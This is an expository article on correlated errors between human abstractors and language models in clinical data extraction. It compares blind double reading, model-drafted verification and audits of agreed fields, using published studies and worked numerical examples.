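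Vinatier, Freyermuth and colleagues (2026) worked in this second way in *Core open science practices in major medical journals*. They wanted a model to check whether medical articles followed practices such as sharing data. Three master's students labelled 303 articles, with two separate readings of each, and an expert settled the disagreements. The same expert helped refine the prompts by checking where the model's answers differed from these labels. This is a sensible and very common way to develop a prompt, but it corrects the model only where it differs from the annotators, so it can't remove a mistake that the model and annotators share.

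A model can also share conventions with people it has had no contact with, because both may have learned from the same guidelines, textbooks and public datasets. This usually helps, since extracting data correctly requires knowing the coding manual. But it can lead both to make the same mistake when the source is wrong, unclear or out of date. If a new edition of a manual changes a definition, an abstractor trained on the old edition may keep using the old definition, and so may a model trained on thousands of articles that use it.

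Public datasets can pass human coders' habits on to models. MIMIC-III is a large database of intensive care records that researchers often use to develop automatic coding, treating the hospital's billing codes as the right answers. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding*, found that coders had left out the most frequent codes up to 35% of the time. If the omissions were random, a model could average them out, since the code would still be present in most of the cases where it belonged. But if coders usually skip a chronic illness that appears only in the patient's history, most notes of that kind will lack the code, and a model will learn to leave it out where a human coder would.

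The same annotators may also have produced the reference standard, which would hide the shared mistake rather than cause it. In the first column of the table above, the model would score 100% against a reference standard based on the abstractors' majority answers, although it gets 600 fields wrong. A model that understood the rule perfectly would score 94%. A project that chose the higher-scoring model would therefore pick the one that shares its abstractors' misunderstanding.

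*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* shows a version of this effect with models in place of annotators. Using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of less accurate models, because they often gave the same wrong answers, and understated the accuracy of models better than the one used as the key.

A faulty reference standard can also make correct answers look like shared errors. When an expert rechecked disagreements in the study by Vinatier and colleagues, about a third of the audited labels on data sharing needed correction, mainly because of differences over the definition. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) examined seven exam questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. For six of them, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right. It is therefore worth checking the reference answer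 before concluding that several readers made the same mistake.

### Has anyone tested this directly?

Some direct evidence that people and models fail on similar problems comes from outside medicine. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people and models the same short everyday reasoning problems and found similar patterns of success and failure. For 15 of 22 combinations of problem type and format, a small Google model's answers resembled individual people's about as closely as people's answers resembled one another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on image recognition in which models trained on more data made mistakes more like people's.

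Similar mistakes don't prove that the model learned them from people, since both might find the same problems hard. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025), which comes closer to the situation in data extraction, reread 46 texts on which models and the original annotators disagreed. Many of the mistakes were the annotators', and in a few cases both sides were wrong in different ways and a third answer was right. Finding errors where the person and the model gave the same wrong answer would require an audit of the fields on which they agreed.

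There is no direct evidence that models used for clinical abstraction repeat their annotators' systematic errors. A proper test would train one model on labels that contain a known misunderstanding and another on corrected labels, then count how often each makes that mistake on new records. No published clinical study seems to have done this. Hoxha and colleagues show that a model and two clinicians made errors on the same patients, but the notes alone can explain most of those cases. It is therefore unknown how much shared training adds in practice, although experiments elsewhere support the mechanism well.

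### Models share mistakes with each other

There is much more evidence about how often two models agree when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined hundreds of models' answers to two large sets of multiple-choice questions.

| | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
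| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models agreed more when they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and design. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so we would expect models to agree more than they would by guessing randomly. But it is harder to explain in this way why more accurate models had more similar errors.

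Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models, whose mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. They compared each model only with others of similar accuracy from different developers. Their measure is zero when two models agree as often as their accuracy alone would predict, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Neither study measures how similar the models' mistakes are to people's, because no people answered the questions alongside them. Two models could fail on the same questions and share no failures with a human abstractor. The models may share training text, design and training methods, while a person has read only some of the same text. Both comparisons with people mentioned earlier, on legal images and on written diagnostic cases, found that models' errors were more similar to each other's than to people's. Multiple-choice exams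 are also very different from a 200-document patient record.

The findings still matter for a project that plans to replace both human readers with models, because a second model from a different company may add less independence than it appears to. The findings also weaken Littlewood and Miller's guarantee for mixed pairs that a person and a model will share no more errors, on average, than the midpoint between the number two people share and the number two models share. For a given accuracy, that limit rises as models become more alike. How far the real figure falls below the limit depends on why they are becoming more alike. Models will also become less useful for checking people if they are converging on what most people would say, including when most people are wrong, but not if they are converging on mistakes peculiar to language models.

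### Two models read the same trials

In one data extraction experiment, two models from early 2024 made the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. Researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to extract 23 facts from each of 17 publications about prostate cancer trials, which made 391 answers per model. The models agreed on 342 answers (87%), and 94% of those were right according to a manually prepared reference standard. This means they agreed on a wrong answer about 5% of the time. Their separate error rates were 11% and 10%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong only about 1% of the time.

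The researchers also reported each model's accuracy on the 49 answers where they disagreed, which is enough to reconstruct the full count.

| | Answers (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Both right | 321 |
| Only GPT-4 Turbo wrong | 25 |
| Only Claude 3 Opus wrong | 20 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 4 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 21 |

The error correlation is about 0.46. Each model was right on only about half of the answers that the other got wrong. (These counts imply error rates of 13% and 12%, slightly above the published ones, probably because the researchers averaged accuracy across publications.)

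Nearly all of the 21 errors the two models agreed on seem to have been omissions. When both models gave the same value, it was almost always correct, but they missed about 8% of the values they should have found. Two blanks always match, and E and colleagues' results suggest the same for human readers. An agreed "not reported" is therefore more suspect than an agreed number.

Some of these omissions may come from processing steps that the two models shared rather than from the models themselves. The same software converted every article for both models, removed appendices and some other sections, and split the rest into pieces. GPT-4 Turbo then put both models' answers into a standard format. A value lost at any of these steps was lost for both models. A person reading the original article would not lose values this way, so 0.46 is probably a poor estimate of the correlation between a model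 and a person. The reference standard may also contain mistakes.

In the last part of the experiment, each model received the other's answers to the 49 disputed questions and could change its own. The models then agreed on 25 of the questions, and about 19 of those answers (76%) were right. On the remaining 6 or so, they agreed on a wrong answer, which raised the number of errors hidden by their agreement from about 21 to 27.

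Today's models are much more accurate than those two and would probably make fewer mistakes of every kind on these articles, but it is unclear which mistakes would remain.

### Do better models leave mostly the ambiguous cases?

If models improve first on the easy fields, their remaining errors will increasingly be on fields that people also find hard. In the earlier example of varying difficulty, the person gets 2% of the easy fields wrong (180 of 9,000) and about 48% of the hard ones (477 of 1,000).

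| Model | Errors by the model | Shared with the person | Model's errors that the person gets right | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the person | 657 | 231 | 65% | 0.31 |
| No errors on easy fields | 477 | 228 | 52% | 0.37 |
| Also half as many errors on hard fields | 239 | 114 | 52% | 0.26 |

In the second row, the model makes 27% fewer errors but shares almost as many with the person as before, because the person would have caught nearly all of the errors that disappeared. In the third row, the number of shared errors halves and the correlation falls, but the person still catches only about half of the model's mistakes. In both cases, a better model leaves a better database, but the person is less likely to catch each error the model still makes.

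Some evidence suggests that models increasingly have trouble with the same cases that people do. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, the recent models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and most of the difficulties involved texts on which people disagreed. In the study of patient safety events, the largest category of apparent failures, 28 of 300 charts, was cases on which the expert reviewers had disagreed. The model failed to extract information in 22 charts and invented drug doses in 6.

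However, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the growing similarity between models. In the heart registry, the models did very badly on arrival times even though the two abstractors agreed on nearly all answers overall. At least some of a model's errors still seem to be errors that people don't share, and these are the ones a human reader can catch.

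Some of the diagnosis lists that Borcard and colleagues used were too vague to score. These lists had no right answer, so two readers who agreed would only have made the same guess. Even a more capable model can't recover a detail that nobody wrote down, and neither can a person. The researchers traced most of the other differences between the models and the clinicians to misapplied scoring rules, which both people and more capable models can learn.

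## Should the reviewer see the model's answer, and which fields need review?

A person and a model can independently make the same mistake because the chart is wrong or the field definition is unclear. If the person sees the model's answer first, they can also copy its mistake by accepting the answer. Hiding the answer prevents such copying, but then the person has to find every value unaided.

### How a visible answer links two readings

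Suppose a model and a person each get a share *a* of the fields wrong, and their errors are independent when they work separately. Now show the person the model's answers. On a share α of the fields, the person accepts the answer without properly reading the source. On the rest, they read the source as if the answer weren't there. The person's error rate is still *a*, because an accepted answer is wrong as often as their own reading would be. But both are now wrong on α*a* + (1 − α)*a*² of the fields, and putting this into the formula for shared errors gives

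*r* = α

A reviewer who accepts three in ten of the model's answers without reading them has an error correlation of 0.3 with the model, even if their errors are otherwise independent.

Automation bias is one reason people accept answers this way. Another is *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer a person sees, which can affect even a reviewer who opens the source. For example, a reviewer with 037 already on the screen finds "3.7 cm" in the pathology report and doesn't read on to the sentence about the invasive part.

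Experiments have found that wrong AI suggestions can greatly reduce clinicians' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

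*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with a real language model. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% and the others 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases with wrong advice, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

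Nobody in that trial worked without AI, so the difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites an experiment on 223 health professionals that did have a baseline without AI, and wrong recommendations reduced their accuracy to below that baseline.

Diagnosis is harder to check than abstraction because no sentence in the chart settles it. The same review reports that automation bias grows as answers become harder to verify, so it should affect a date of surgery less than a cancer stage that depends on four documents. Adding the model's reasoning doesn't reliably help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw a biased answer often failed to improve or got worse, and showing them the model's chain of reasoning did not undo the effect. Links to the source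 passage didn't make verification more accurate in Li's trial, though they ought to be more useful than an explanation.

Reviewers are also likely to pay less attention when errors are rare, as people who check typed data seem to. They could therefore catch a smaller share of a better model's errors. Suppose the model's error rate falls from 8% to 2%, and the reviewer, now trusting it more, catches 30% of the errors instead of 60%. The share of fields left wrong in the database still falls, from 3.2% to 1.4%. But the reviewer now corrects only 0.6 fields in every hundred, down from 4.8, for the same amount of reading.

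Omissions are the hardest errors to notice because a blank gives the reviewer no value to compare with the source. To confirm that a field should be blank, the reviewer has to search the whole record, which is the work the draft was supposed to save. In *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025) tested three models on 58 trial reports. The models gave mostly correct values but consistently left out key information. Reviewers seem better at catching invented facts. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomized trial, general cardiologists reported clinically significant invented facts in 6.5% of a model's responses, and cardiologists overseeing the model usually identified them.

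### Six reviews, each extracted twice

Systematic reviews again provide the better experiment. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, ran two teams side by side in six ongoing reviews, covering 63 studies and 9,341 data elements. In one team, one person extracted the data and another checked them. In the other, Anthropic's Claude made the first extraction and a person checked it. That team used Claude 2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, all much weaker than current models. Adjudicators then compared the two versions without knowing which team had produced each.

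The error types and times below come from Gartlehner's (2025) talk on the study, *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*.

| | Model draft, human check | Human draft, human check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Sensitivity (available data correctly extracted) | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Positive predictive value (extracted data that were correct) | 99.2% | 98.9% |
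| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data put in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculations | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Invented data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

Two percentage points of accuracy amount to about 190 fewer wrong values, most of them not serious. The teams differed by only about 19 values on major errors, which could lead to a wrong conclusion if uncorrected, and the confidence intervals overlap. So replacing the first person with a model did not visibly reduce accuracy, and it saved a median of 41 minutes per study, about a third of the time. The saving varied between reviews, and in one, on nerve blocks for pain after heart and lung surgery, the team with the model took longer, 85 minutes against 60. Gartlehner and colleagues also found time hard to track consistently.

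Missed data were the most common error in both teams, so having a human check the draft didn't solve that problem, whoever wrote it. The very high positive predictive values must depend on a narrow definition of a wrong value, because misplaced, miscalculated and invented data together made up more than 3% of all items.

The study cannot show whether the person should see the model's answer, because in both teams the second reader saw the first reader's work. It compares having a model write the first draft with having a person write it. No arm had a person and a model, or two people, extract the data separately. These figures also omit the accuracy of Claude's drafts before the check, so they cannot show how many errors the checkers removed and how many they added.

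The two teams' values matched on 77.2% of the items and differed on 22.8%. Their error rates add up to only 20.0%, so on at least 2.8% of the items, about 260, the teams differed even though neither was wrong. An earlier version of the talk, Gartlehner (2024), explains how this could happen. Vague definitions let one team record results for everyone assigned to a treatment while the other recorded results for those who followed the protocol.

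According to the talks, the adjudicators went back to the article when the values differed. If both teams recorded the same wrong value, it would count as correct, so the true accuracy of both would be somewhat lower than the accuracy in the table. The adjudicators also noted when both teams were wrong in different ways. Since the teams worked separately, a count of those items would give at least a partial measure of how much their errors overlap.

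*Comparing the accuracy of AI-assisted data extraction versus human double extraction* (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) is the protocol of a randomized trial in which some participants check a model's extraction and others do traditional double extraction, in pairs. Both groups extract event counts and group sizes from ten sleep medicine trials. This will at last test a checked model draft against double extraction, but it too has no arm in which a person and a model work blind to each other. The team planned to publish in 2026, but no results seem to have appeared yet. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is the protocol for another comparison of model-assisted and human extraction.

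Elicit, a company that sells software for systematic reviews, reports that in a randomized non-inferiority trial its software had a "hallucination rate" of 1.0% across 5,100 data points, matching that of experienced human reviewers. This is the vendor's own summary, and a program that left every field blank would have a hallucination rate of zero, so the rate is a poor measure of omissions. In a separate test of the software, Bianchi and Vogt (2025) concluded that people need to verify its output and may have to complete some fields themselves, such as the effect of the intervention.

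### Two reviewers with the same draft

Lu, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Large Language Model Framework*, compared reviewers who saw a model's answer with reviewers who did not. The task was to determine from patients' records whether each of 160 patients had had a skin reaction to immune checkpoint inhibitors, a class of cancer drugs that often cause such reactions. Two reviewers read the clinical notes unaided. Two others saw a yes-or-no answer from GPT-4o and the excerpts supporting it. None of the four was a dermatologist, and one dermatologist's review of the charts served as the reference standard.

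| | Unaided pair | Assisted pair |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (real reactions found) | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Specificity (patients without one correctly cleared) | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| F1 (combines sensitivity with the share of reported reactions that were real) | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Patients on whom the two reviewers agreed | 76.5% | 92.6% |
| Agreement beyond chance (kappa) | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Time per chart, by the reviewers' own estimate | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |

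The abstract puts the time saving at about half, but 15 minutes to 10 is a third, and nobody timed the reviews.

Lu and colleagues present the higher agreement as a benefit, and some of it is, because more accurate reviewers agree more often. But two reviewers who see the same draft are also anchored to it. We can estimate how much their errors overlap from the published figures, using the earlier formula for the discrepancy rate. The precision figures imply that about 35% of the patients had a reaction. The rest of the estimate assumes that the sensitivities and specificities are averages over each pair.

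| | Unaided pair | Assisted pair |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | 16% | 8% |
| Only one reviewer wrong | 23.5% | 7.4% |
| Both reviewers wrong | about 4% | about 5% |
| Error correlation | about 0.1 | about 0.5 |

The assisted pair made about two-thirds fewer errors that comparing their answers would reveal, but no fewer that it would miss. If their errors had been unrelated, two reviewers this accurate would have agreed on about 85% of patients, but this pair agreed on 92.6%.

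We would expect this pattern if the model's answer anchored both reviewers. If the model misses a rash, or its excerpts leave out the note that mentions one, both reviewers may miss it too. But the model may instead have prevented easy mistakes, leaving errors on the patients everyone finds difficult, or the dermatologist may have been wrong about a few patients. Both reviewers were wrong about only six to eight patients in each group, and with two reviewers per group, the assisted pair may simply have been better. Checking whether the model was also wrong about those patients would help distinguish these explanations. Giving each reviewer a draft from a different model would test for anchoring more directly.

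A larger experiment outside medicine shows that visible suggestions can cause agreement with the model. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, paid 410 crowdworkers to assign themes to quotations from community conversations. Of the themes GPT-4 suggested, 40% were chosen by a majority of workers when the suggestions were hidden, and 81% to 87% when they were visible. The share chosen by all five workers rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance. One theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, was assigned to 4 quotations without suggestions and 19 with them. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident but were no faster.

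GPT-4's own F1 score also rose, from 0.47 to 0.79, when Schroeder and colleagues graded it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A hospital that judges its model by how rarely reviewers change the draft would overestimate the model's accuracy in the same way. The model's influence on reviewers is probably weaker with charts, where most fields have a right answer and the reviewers are trained, but Lu's figures are some evidence that it exists there too.

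### Does checking improve on the better reader?

Gartlehner's and Lu's assisted reviewers did better than people without a model, as assisted people usually do, but this is an easier test than beating the model alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, most of them with older kinds of AI. Their update for generative AI, *AutoAnalysis*, published in October 2026, has 1,955 results from 420 papers. Differences are in standard deviations.

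| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The last figure comes from only 171 of the results, because few experiments in the update also measured the AI alone. Results varied widely between experiments, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular project.

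A reviewer could barely improve on a good model. Suppose the model gets 200 of 10,000 fields wrong. A reviewer who corrects half of these errors, but also changes 1% of the right values to wrong ones, leaves 100 + 98 = 198 errors, only two fewer than before. Lu's assisted reviewers did seem to outperform the model alone, which had a sensitivity of 0.82 and a specificity of 0.88, although the researchers measured the model's performance on a different sample.

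*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reply to the 2024 analysis, argues that research has given people too little opportunity to learn to work with the AI. An abstractor who uses the same system for a year and is told which errors got through might learn to distrust the arrival times it extracts and accept its laboratory values. The experiments on diagnosis described above were much too short to test this.

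*AutoAnalysis* is also an example of the problem it studies, because AI agents found the papers and extracted all the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, and an agent built on a different family of models checked more. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that models from different families may make similar errors. Their 2024 analysis of almost entirely different studies found a result in the same direction, so extraction errors are less likely to explain the result in *AutoAnalysis*.

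### What happens when the answer stays hidden

The strongest evidence for blind reading comes from Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026). *Beyond AI advice* compared two arrangements on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 judgements on questions such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. In one, a person saw the AI's answer and made the decision. In the other, a person and the AI answered separately, and if they differed, a second person, also working blind, broke the tie. The second arrangement, which the researchers simulated from answers people had given without AI, was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

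The advantage came from the cases where the first person and the AI disagreed.

| | AI right, first person wrong (21% of cases) | AI wrong, first person right (13% of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer right when the person sees the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| Final answer right when a second person breaks the tie | 71% | 47% |

People who saw the AI's advice mostly kept their own first answer, whether or not it was right. This looks like the opposite of automation bias, and the timing of the advice may explain it. Dratsch's radiologists saw a suggestion while they were deciding, whereas people who have already answered seem to be anchored to their own answer.

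About 34 of every 100 cases were disagreements. People with advice got 17 or 18 of those right, the tiebreaker got about 21, and the AI also got 21. On these averages, always siding with the AI would have worked as well as having a second person break the tie. The tiebreaker rejected the AI's wrong answers less than half the time, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's theory that disputed cases tend to be hard for everyone.

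Clinical adjudicators should do better than this because they can see both values and look for the passage that decides between them, whereas a second person judging a photograph can only add another opinion. Choosing skilled adjudicators also helps. When a high performer broke the tie, accuracy was 5.6 to 17 points higher than with AI advice, depending on the first person's ability. When a low performer broke it, accuracy was lower than with AI advice. Tiebreaks were needed in 22% to 49% of cases, so the blind arrangement also took more human work.

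A compromise is to show the model's answer only after the reviewer has recorded their own. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of annotation in several languages, did this to avoid anchoring and had an expert review the disagreements. Using an expert matters because Berger's figures suggest that the first reviewer, if left to settle the disagreements, would keep their own wrong answer about two times in three.

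### Choosing the fields

The easiest way to choose fields for review is to have a program look for contradictions, such as surgery before birth, more patients with a side effect than patients in the group, or an invasive part larger than the whole tumour. A program can also flag values that look odd. In a small early test that Gartlehner describes in the 2024 talk, the human reference data gave one trial's mean disease duration as 18.0 with a standard deviation of 1.1, but the standard deviation in the article was 11.1. A rule that flagged unusually small standard deviations would probably have caught this error. No such rule would catch a tumour size of 037 recorded in place of 014, because both are ordinary sizes.

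Field type can be a good guide to what needs review if the model's errors are concentrated in a few fields. In *AI-driven evidence synthesis*, Claude got 98 of 1,873 items wrong, and 79 of those were numbers of participants. A reviewer who corrected all 79 and checked nothing else would cut the error rate from 5.2% to 1.0%. But the hard fields differ from one kind of record to another, so each project needs a pilot on its own documents. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak sort fields by difficulty and by how much an error would matter, then assign them to automation, human review or human judgement. The exploratory results in *AutoAnalysis* offer some support for such a division, since people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task.

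A reviewer can check filled fields against the model's passages, but should search the source for blank fields as if there were no draft, because the model may have missed a value. For fields that the source often leaves out, the risk is that the model will make up a value. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* found that the model gave false information more often when the article hadn't reported the item.

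Choosing fields for review by the model's stated confidence can miss errors, because a model can be confident and wrong. The models in the heart registry study, for example, almost never declined to answer. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (Babaeipour, Charest and Wright, 2026), people helped build reference answers for trial protocols by reviewing the cases in which the adjudicating model had low confidence, plus a random sample. The random sample is essential because only it can reveal mistakes the model made with high confidence.

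Running the model twice and comparing the answers can flag possible errors without relying on the model's self-reported confidence. In Gartlehner's early test, Claude 2 got 6 of 160 items wrong. Four weeks later, the same prompts produced about 5 errors, only one of them on the same item as before. The two runs differed on about 11 items, and a reviewer who checked only those would have seen five of the six original errors. These numbers are tiny and the model is old. A second run is a very cheap way to find random errors, but it will repeat systematic ones.

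### Which arrangement suits which project?

| | Model as blind second reader | Model drafts, person verifies | Person reviews selected fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | Those only one reader makes, including omissions | Wrong and invented values more easily than omissions | Only those in the selected fields |
| Errors added | The adjudicator chooses the wrong value | The reviewer changes a right value | The same as verification, but on fewer fields |
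| Human time | A full reading, plus every disagreement | About a third less than people alone for Gartlehner and Lu | Depends on the share of fields selected |

How good a verifier has to be depends on the alternative. The next table assumes that a person working alone would get 657 of 10,000 fields wrong, that an adjudicator settles 5% of the blind pair's disagreements wrongly, and that when both readers are wrong, they give the same value. The last column shows the share of the model's errors that a verifier must catch to make the database as accurate as the blind pair's, assuming the verifier never changes a correct value to a wrong one.

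| Errors by the model | Error correlation | Errors left by the blind pair | Share a verifier must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 657 | 0 | 105 | 84% |
| 657 | 0.3 | 270 | 59% |
| 200 | 0 | 55 | 73% |
| 200 | 0.3 | 148 | 26% |

The case for verification is strongest in the last row. The model there is much more accurate than the person, and the two tend to fail on the same fields, so a separate human reading adds little. Catching a quarter of the model's errors is a modest demand, especially if one sentence in the record settles each field and the reviewer can open it with a click. Verification also suits projects where nobody is qualified to adjudicate, or where one person would otherwise work alone.

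Blind reading works best in the first row, where the readers are equally accurate and make unrelated errors. To do as well, a verifier would have to catch 84% of the model's errors, a higher share than people caught when they read typed data aloud in Kawado's experiment. The case for blind reading is even stronger for fields that readers often miss altogether, because a blind reader has to search for them. But with a model as weak as the one in the endometriosis study, the benefit disappears if the adjudicator is wrong more than 9% of the time.

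Some researchers already recommend a model as the second reader. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, propose that one person and one AI tool extract the data and another person reconcile the two versions. They base this on scores of 88.8% to 92.2% against data that two people had extracted. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* relies on similar evidence, in which 92.4% of the answers were at least satisfactory. These scores show that the tools are reasonably accurate, but not how many of the first person's errors they would catch.

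Lu's figures allow a rough comparison on real charts. If the model was as accurate on the 160 patients as in its separate test, it got about 14% of them wrong, compared with 8% for an assisted reviewer. Pairing the model blind with one of the unaided reviewers would have left fewer errors than the assisted reviewer made, provided an adjudicator got fewer than 24% of the disagreements wrong. With an error correlation of 0.3, the limit would be 13%. The adjudicator would have had to read between a fifth and a quarter of the charts. At 15 minutes a chart, the blind pair would take 18 or 19 minutes of human time per patient, compared with 10 for an assisted reviewer, and some of that time would probably be a dermatologist's.

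For most studies, that is too much work to do for every field. In a cancer study, a person might record tumour size and stage without seeing the model's answers, because the study's conclusions depend on those fields. The person might verify the model's list of drugs, and check the year of surgery only in a random sample of records, alongside an automatic check.

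## How can shared errors be measured when agreement hides them?

The choice between a blind pair and a verifier depends heavily on the error correlation. A project can't measure that correlation by resolving disagreements, because matching errors don't produce a disagreement.

### Checking only the disagreements

*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction*, the June 2026 protocol, illustrates the problem. In one team, one person will extract data from 100 trials in children and another will verify the values. In the other, one person will use Claude Sonnet 4.6 to extract the same data and another will verify them. A senior adjudicator, who won't know which team is which, will compare the two versions and look up the answer wherever they differ. The adjudicator won't check items the teams agree on, and the researchers will calculate accuracy from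 the disputed items alone.

Accuracy on the items where the teams disagree shows which team is right more often, but not how often either is wrong. The study will cover 4,400 items. Suppose each team gets 440 of them wrong, including 176 where both give the same wrong answer. The teams will disagree on 528 items and each will be right on half of those, so both will score 50%. If each team instead gets only 44 items wrong, with no overlap, they will disagree on 88 items and both will still score 50%. Counting the agreed items as correct would give each team an error rate of 6% in the first case, when the true rate is 10%.

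As in Gartlehner and colleagues' study, the adjudicator will at least record when both teams are wrong in different ways.

Researchers who evaluate medical tests have long known about this problem, which they call *discrepant resolution*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned against it in 2007. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* gives an invented example in which 220 people take a new test and an older, imperfect one. The tests agree on 211 people, and both are wrong about 7 of those.

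| | All 220 people | The 9 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| New test wrong | 8 | 1 |
| Old test wrong | 15 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 7 | 0 |

The old test makes fewer than twice as many errors as the new one, but someone counting only the nine cases where the tests disagree would conclude that it makes eight times as many. The correlation between the two tests' errors is 0.62, which can't be detected from those nine cases.

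Some investigators go further and replace the old test's result with the correct one wherever the tests differed, which in this example raises the apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. The FDA points out that settling the disputes by tossing a coin would also raise it, because results can only move from disagreement to agreement. Some recent work avoids this problem. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* used a third test to recheck 86 disputed results, and it matched the new system 55 times. The study did not reclassify any result, since the third test could be wrong too.

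Resolving disagreements still helps clean a database. To measure accuracy, the FDA wants researchers to check at least some of the agreed cases as well, against a true reference standard. The protocol's adjudicator could do this with little extra work, because they will already have many of the articles open. Checking three randomly chosen agreed items from each of the 100 trials would make an audit of 300 items.

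### Auditing the fields on which readers agree

Suppose an auditor extracts 300 randomly chosen agreed fields from the source, without seeing either reader's answer, and every value matches. If a share *p* of all agreed fields is wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 1%. This result therefore rules out error rates much above 1% with 95% confidence, but 10,000 agreed fields could still contain 100 errors. Ruling out more than 10 errors would take an audit of about 3,000 fields, again with every value matching.

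Ordinary quality checks are often smaller than this. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) describes a dataset of facts that Google's models extracted from hospital discharge summaries. The developers calculated that they needed to review at least 171 cases per section to measure accuracy to within 6 percentage points. A sample of that size can show that a section is mostly right, but even a perfect score would not rule out an error rate of 1.7%, and shared errors may well be rarer than that.

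An audit of 300 fields can still show that two readers' errors are correlated, though it can't measure the correlation precisely. In the earlier example of two readers who each get 657 of 10,000 fields wrong, the audit would find one or two shared errors on average if the readers were independent, and seven or eight if their error correlation were 0.3. If it found seven, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 90 to 430 shared errors in the whole database, and the correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5.

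Sampling some kinds of agreed field more heavily makes better use of the auditor's time. When two models extracted data from prostate cancer trials, nearly all of their matching errors seemed to be omissions, so a project might want to audit more of the agreed blanks. Suppose it has 8,000 agreed values and 1,000 agreed blanks, and the auditor checks 150 of each and finds 1 wrong value and 12 wrong blanks. Scaling up each group separately gives about 53 wrong values and 80 wrong blanks, or 133 errors. Applying the combined error rate of 13 in 300 to all 9,000 fields would give 390, which is too high because blanks make up half of the sample but only a ninth of the agreed fields.

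Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, worked out this method for medical tests, including the margins of error. In their invented example, an imperfect reference test and a new test sort 3,000 specimens into four groups: both positive, both negative, and the two kinds of disagreement. A perfect third test then checks 200 specimens from each group. These 800 checks measure the new test's sensitivity as precisely as about 1,450 checks on randomly chosen specimens. The method doesn't require the two tests' errors to be independent, which is the main reason to prefer it here.

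However, the auditor can make the same errors as the two readers. An auditor who sees the agreed value may accept it, for the same reasons that verifiers accept a model's draft. The auditor should also have the whole record, because one who reads only the documents that the two readers had will repeat any false statement in them. Finally, an auditor who learned the coding rules from the same people as the first reader may misunderstand the rules in the same way, as can happen with a reference standard made by the same annotators.

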